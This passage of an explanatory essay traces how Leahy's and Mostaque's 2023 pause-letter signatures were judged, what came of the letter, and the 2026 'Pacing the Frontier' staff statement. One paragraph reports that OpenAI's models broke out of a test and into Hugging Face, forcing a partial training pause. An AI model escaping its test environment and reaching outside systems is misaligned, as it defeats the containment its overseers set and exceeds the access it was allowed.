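When Labenz asked in late 2024 whether governments should enforce a pause, Mostaque said it was too late and that the letter had been the last chance. Since then, he said, the world's largest companies had committed themselves to AI, and governments believed they had to keep up. He expected the incoming Trump administration to push AI ahead at full speed. He rejected a limit on how much computation each organisation could use, because he thought nobody could coordinate it globally. Instead he wanted any AI that makes decisions in a regulated industry to have transparent training data.

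By then he put the chance of doom at 50%, a much darker view than the one he had given the BBC. He repeated the figure, which has no time limit, in May and July 2026. He told Labenz that the danger was probably higher without AI, because people were already doing badly at holding their societies together. In the debate with Yampolskiy he called such estimates a conversation starter that nobody could really quantify, so the number is best read as a measure of how worried he is.

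His definitions also shift. In the July interview he predicted AGI in three to four years. In the debate soon afterwards he said it had already arrived, defining it as AI that an observer cannot tell from a human worker on the other side of a screen.

The debate's host, Brian Keating, asked both men to imagine a button that would either pause all frontier training permanently or release the parameters of every frontier model to the public. Mostaque was the best-known advocate of open release, but he chose the pause, calling frontier training "the most dangerous thing". He added that open models would then catch up anyway, so the choice also fitted his older cause.

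He still saw no practical way to do it. Developers now needed much less computation to reach a dangerous level of ability, he said, and the latest models fell below the "pause level" of 10²⁷ operations discussed years earlier. The pause letter contained no such number, and 10²⁷ is about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4, so a model could fall below it and still be far above the limit Mostaque had endorsed in 2023. But he was right that any fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as developers need less of it, and Leahy's proposed cap had the same weakness. Regularly lowering the limit would bring more and more developers under the law.

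## How the two signatures were judged, and what followed

In the spring of 2023, few people examined Leahy's or Mostaque's reasons for signing, and most reporters just listed them as company heads. Fortune's first report led with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, then named Mostaque as the head of Stability AI and Leahy as the head of Conjecture, "another A.I. lab". A day later, Mathews (2023) listed both men again in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* and added that nobody from OpenAI had signed, although the institute was still vetting new names.

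Neither London company was training anything close to GPT-4, so the two men were mostly asking other companies to stop. Readers of these lists could easily have concluded instead that some of OpenAI's direct competitors wanted to stop. OpenAI's absence mattered more, because the pause needed every leading developer to take part. Mathews doubted that companies that had invested billions of dollars in their models would agree to wait.

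Musk's motives for signing were easier to question. He had co-founded OpenAI and been its largest early donor, and in March 2023 he attacked it for becoming a "maximum-profit company" under Microsoft's control. He had also just registered his own AI company. None of this applied to Leahy or Mostaque. Critics published little specifically about their signatures, and most of what they wrote about the two men that year concerned their companies.

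### Would a pause have helped them catch up?

A pause in frontier training holds back the leading companies while those below the limit keep working, so a company that is behind has a commercial reason to want one. Stability AI could have kept training its small language models, but it was losing money and could hardly have afforded to catch up with GPT-4. The pause would probably not have held back its rivals in image generation, which was its main business.

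Mostaque may have gained some publicity from appearing on a list with famous scientists while he was looking for investors. But he was also endorsing audits, legal liability and new regulators, which could have made it harder to release open models. A chief executive who thought only of the company's interests would have had good reason not to sign.

Conjecture stood to gain in a different way. Its method of building AI, cognitive emulation, was slow, and would have looked more attractive to customers and investors if the fast method were paused. In a June 2023 assessment of the company, two anonymous critics pointed out that a competitor with the latest models could copy any successful product Conjecture made. Conjecture would then have to train such models itself or pay a rival for them. A pause would have eased that pressure. The critics also wrote that the company had largely failed to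 raise money from safety-minded investors, so it needed commercial success.

However, Leahy wanted the pause to last until somebody could control the next system, whereas a company hoping to overtake the leaders would need it to end at some point. The cap on computing power that he proposed in 2024 would have applied to Conjecture too, and he eventually left the industry for a nonprofit. These later choices don't prove what he was thinking in March 2023, but they are hard to explain as part of a plan to overtake competitors.

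If self-interest influenced either man, that would be a reason to rely less on his word and more on evidence that others can check, but it would not weaken the case for a pause.

### Launching products while asking for a pause

Mollman raised the question of consistency in May 2023, writing that Mostaque had signed the letter but that Stability AI was "racing ahead" in developing new products and wooing investors. The company was not breaking the letter's terms, since none of its models came near the threshold. It is also consistent to want a rule that binds everyone and to keep competing until there is one.

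Mostaque's support for open models is harder to reconcile with his signature. The anonymous critics argued that open release could make a future moratorium much harder, perhaps impossible, to enforce. Anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep training it. Stability AI's own language models were too weak in 2023 for this to matter much. But if a company with a frontier model had followed the same policy, a pause would have left that model with developers whom nobody could supervise. Unlike the objection about product launches, this one concerns whether a pause could work, as well as what people think of Mostaque.

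The critics made a similar complaint about Leahy. They said that by founding EleutherAI he had helped create Stability AI and so added to the race, though they thought Conjecture had contributed far less to it than OpenAI or Anthropic. They also listed his changes of mind about releasing language models. In 2019 he published the code for his copy of GPT-2 and some smaller models, but held back the full version until a week after OpenAI released its own. By 2021 he was arguing that open release would help alignment research, and in 2022 Conjecture adopted its policy of secrecy.

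Conjecture replied that the critics had mistaken a careful judgement about small models for rashness. That is a fair answer for the early releases, and it is reasonable to become more cautious as models become more capable. The critics' concern about the future was stronger, since Leahy could overturn the secrecy policy himself if he came under commercial pressure. Conjecture also wrote in its defence that no leader of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic had signed the pause letter, even though stopping was the reasonable course for anyone without a solution to alignment.

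### Were they reliable witnesses?

On 4 June 2023, Forbes published an article accusing Mostaque of misleading people about his education, his company's partners and its role in creating Stable Diffusion. Its reporters had interviewed more than 30 people. Mostaque published a rebuttal, and PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reported both the accusations and his answers.

Björn Ommer, the professor who led the research behind Stable Diffusion, told Forbes that as far as he knew, Stability AI had not heard of the model when his team created it. He said the company "jumped on this wagon only later on". Mostaque answered that Stability AI had repeatedly called itself a collaborator, alongside Ommer's group and the company Runway. Both accounts can be true, but Forbes also reported that Mostaque had issued press releases that left out the model's origins.

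Forbes also found that Mostaque did not have the Oxford master's degree he claimed. He said he had never attended his graduation and so technically held neither a bachelor's nor a master's degree. He had since paid £60 to receive both by post. The discrepancy was minor, because Oxford grants its graduates the master's without further courses.

The business claims were more serious. Forbes reported that Mostaque had boasted of an 80% discount from Amazon's cloud service, but a Stability AI spokesperson said there was no special deal. Three former employees said Amazon had threatened to cut the company off over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Mostaque called the relationship a strategic alliance for which Amazon had built a dedicated computing cluster, and attributed the unpaid bills to "payment timing issues" that the company had since resolved.

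Mostaque had also told investors that UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank were partners. Three of the four had no record of a partnership, and UNESCO knew only of an early Covid-19 data project. PetaPixel found that his rebuttal did not address this.

Fortune (2024) reported that Cyrus Hodes, another co-founder, had sued Mostaque and the company in 2023, alleging that he had been duped into selling his stake months before a large fundraising round. Both denied the allegations.

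Together, these reports are a good reason to seek confirmation of Mostaque's claims about his own work, such as his statement that Stability AI built a powerful speech model and withheld it. They hardly affect his argument for the pause, which rested on the leading developers' own fears. The chief executives of three of those developers had confirmed such fears by signing the extinction statement five days before the Forbes article.

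The anonymous critics questioned Leahy's reliability too. Their clearest example was from June 2019, when he announced that he had replicated GPT-2. His model was weaker than the smallest model in the GPT-2 series. He had made a mistake in the code that measured its performance and had mixed test data into the training data. He admitted the errors publicly. The critics also called the project impressive for an undergraduate.

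The critics also made more serious accusations that outsiders cannot check. Citing confidential sources, they wrote that Leahy had told investors Conjecture was more interested in products than it was, and that the company had exaggerated its standing when talking to government officials. In the comments, a researcher who had spoken to current and former staff had the opposite impression, that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Another commenter found this unconvincing because investors usually want profits. The critics stood by their sources. Conjecture complained that the assessment was unbalanced and said it could not respond to claims about private conversations when the critics had withheld the details.

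The critics' judgement of Conjecture's research is more relevant to the pause. They thought most of its published work was of low quality and doubted that cognitive emulation was practical. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak. One commenter defended its approach of trying many ideas quickly, which produces little until one succeeds. The critics answered that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to devote to speculation. If they were right, Leahy had less to offer as a safe alternative during a halt. But his case for a halt depended on OpenAI and Google not understanding their models well, and a poor record at Conjecture is no evidence that they did.

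### Six months without a pause

No company announced a pause. In September, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* said of the letter, "It Didn't Work". According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, Google was by then preparing to release its next-generation model, Gemini, that autumn. Large training runs take months, so Google very probably trained Gemini during the proposed pause.

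Governments did not impose a moratorium either. Britain, where both men had their companies, published its AI plans the day the letter made the news and promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

In its six-month review, the Future of Life Institute listed some political results: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. The letter was only partly responsible, because European lawmakers were already negotiating their law when it appeared and ChatGPT had put AI in the news months earlier. Gary Marcus, one of eight signatories who contributed statements, saw "not enough action". He wrote that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to being open about its training data. Neither Leahy nor Mostaque was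 among the eight.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, nevertheless considered the letter a success. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. But the letter does ask for an immediate pause, and he said this after the attempt had failed, so he may have been describing a more modest goal than he originally had.

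Tegmark, who led the campaign for the letter, still wanted a pause. The Decoder reported that he told the Guardian the competition was "a race to the bottom" and wanted companies to stop making more powerful models until they could meet agreed safety standards. He also called for strict control of open models, comparing their release to handing out blueprints for biological weapons. He firmly disagreed with one of the letter's best-known signatories about this.

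Mostaque had asked the companies to "coordinate and carry on", but they continued without coordinating. If he expected them to stop voluntarily, he was too hopeful. Leahy's later demand for binding law looks more realistic, though no government had tried that either. His belief that six months would be too short remained untested because nobody had stopped for even that long.

### What AI company staff asked for in 2026

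The next prominent appeal came on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development, in case they were needed. The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories were particularly worried that AI would soon design its own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

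This modest request attracted people who had not signed the pause letter, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, thought the wording was masterful because people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. He quoted an early count which found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed, though senior people were more likely to have done so. Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter as a step in the right direction, complained that the new statement was still "softpedaling" the danger.

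A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman as saying that the breach had forced the company to pause model training. The pause covered only parts of OpenAI's frontier work, but it shows that a leading developer can stop some training without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

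Pachocki's admission supports what Leahy had been saying since 2023 about the state of alignment. It is stronger evidence than Leahy's own word because it came from a company with strong reasons to sound confident. It does not show whether a failure of control would be permanent or whether a worldwide ban could work.

Critics again accused signatories of self-interest, saying they were trying to hype their products or shape regulation in their own favour. O'Callahan (2026), who had also signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signatory he knew was sincere. He could speak only for the people he knew, and Altman had said that OpenAI helped shape the statement's language. But as in 2023, whether the signatories are right about the danger matters more than their motives.

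In late 2024 Mostaque called the pause letter the last chance for a pause. He was too pessimistic about the politics, since leading companies later asked governments to prepare for a slowdown, but he may still prove right that no pause will happen. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert said that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. At the end of November 2026, four months after signing the staff statement, Amodei wrote that he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies could build it safely.

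Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an agreement with China. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone. This is close to Leahy's original complaint that six months was too short.

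In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a joint article for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour called for a narrower and more permanent measure, a government prohibition on superintelligence. They rejected a ban on new American data centres because it would not directly address the risks.
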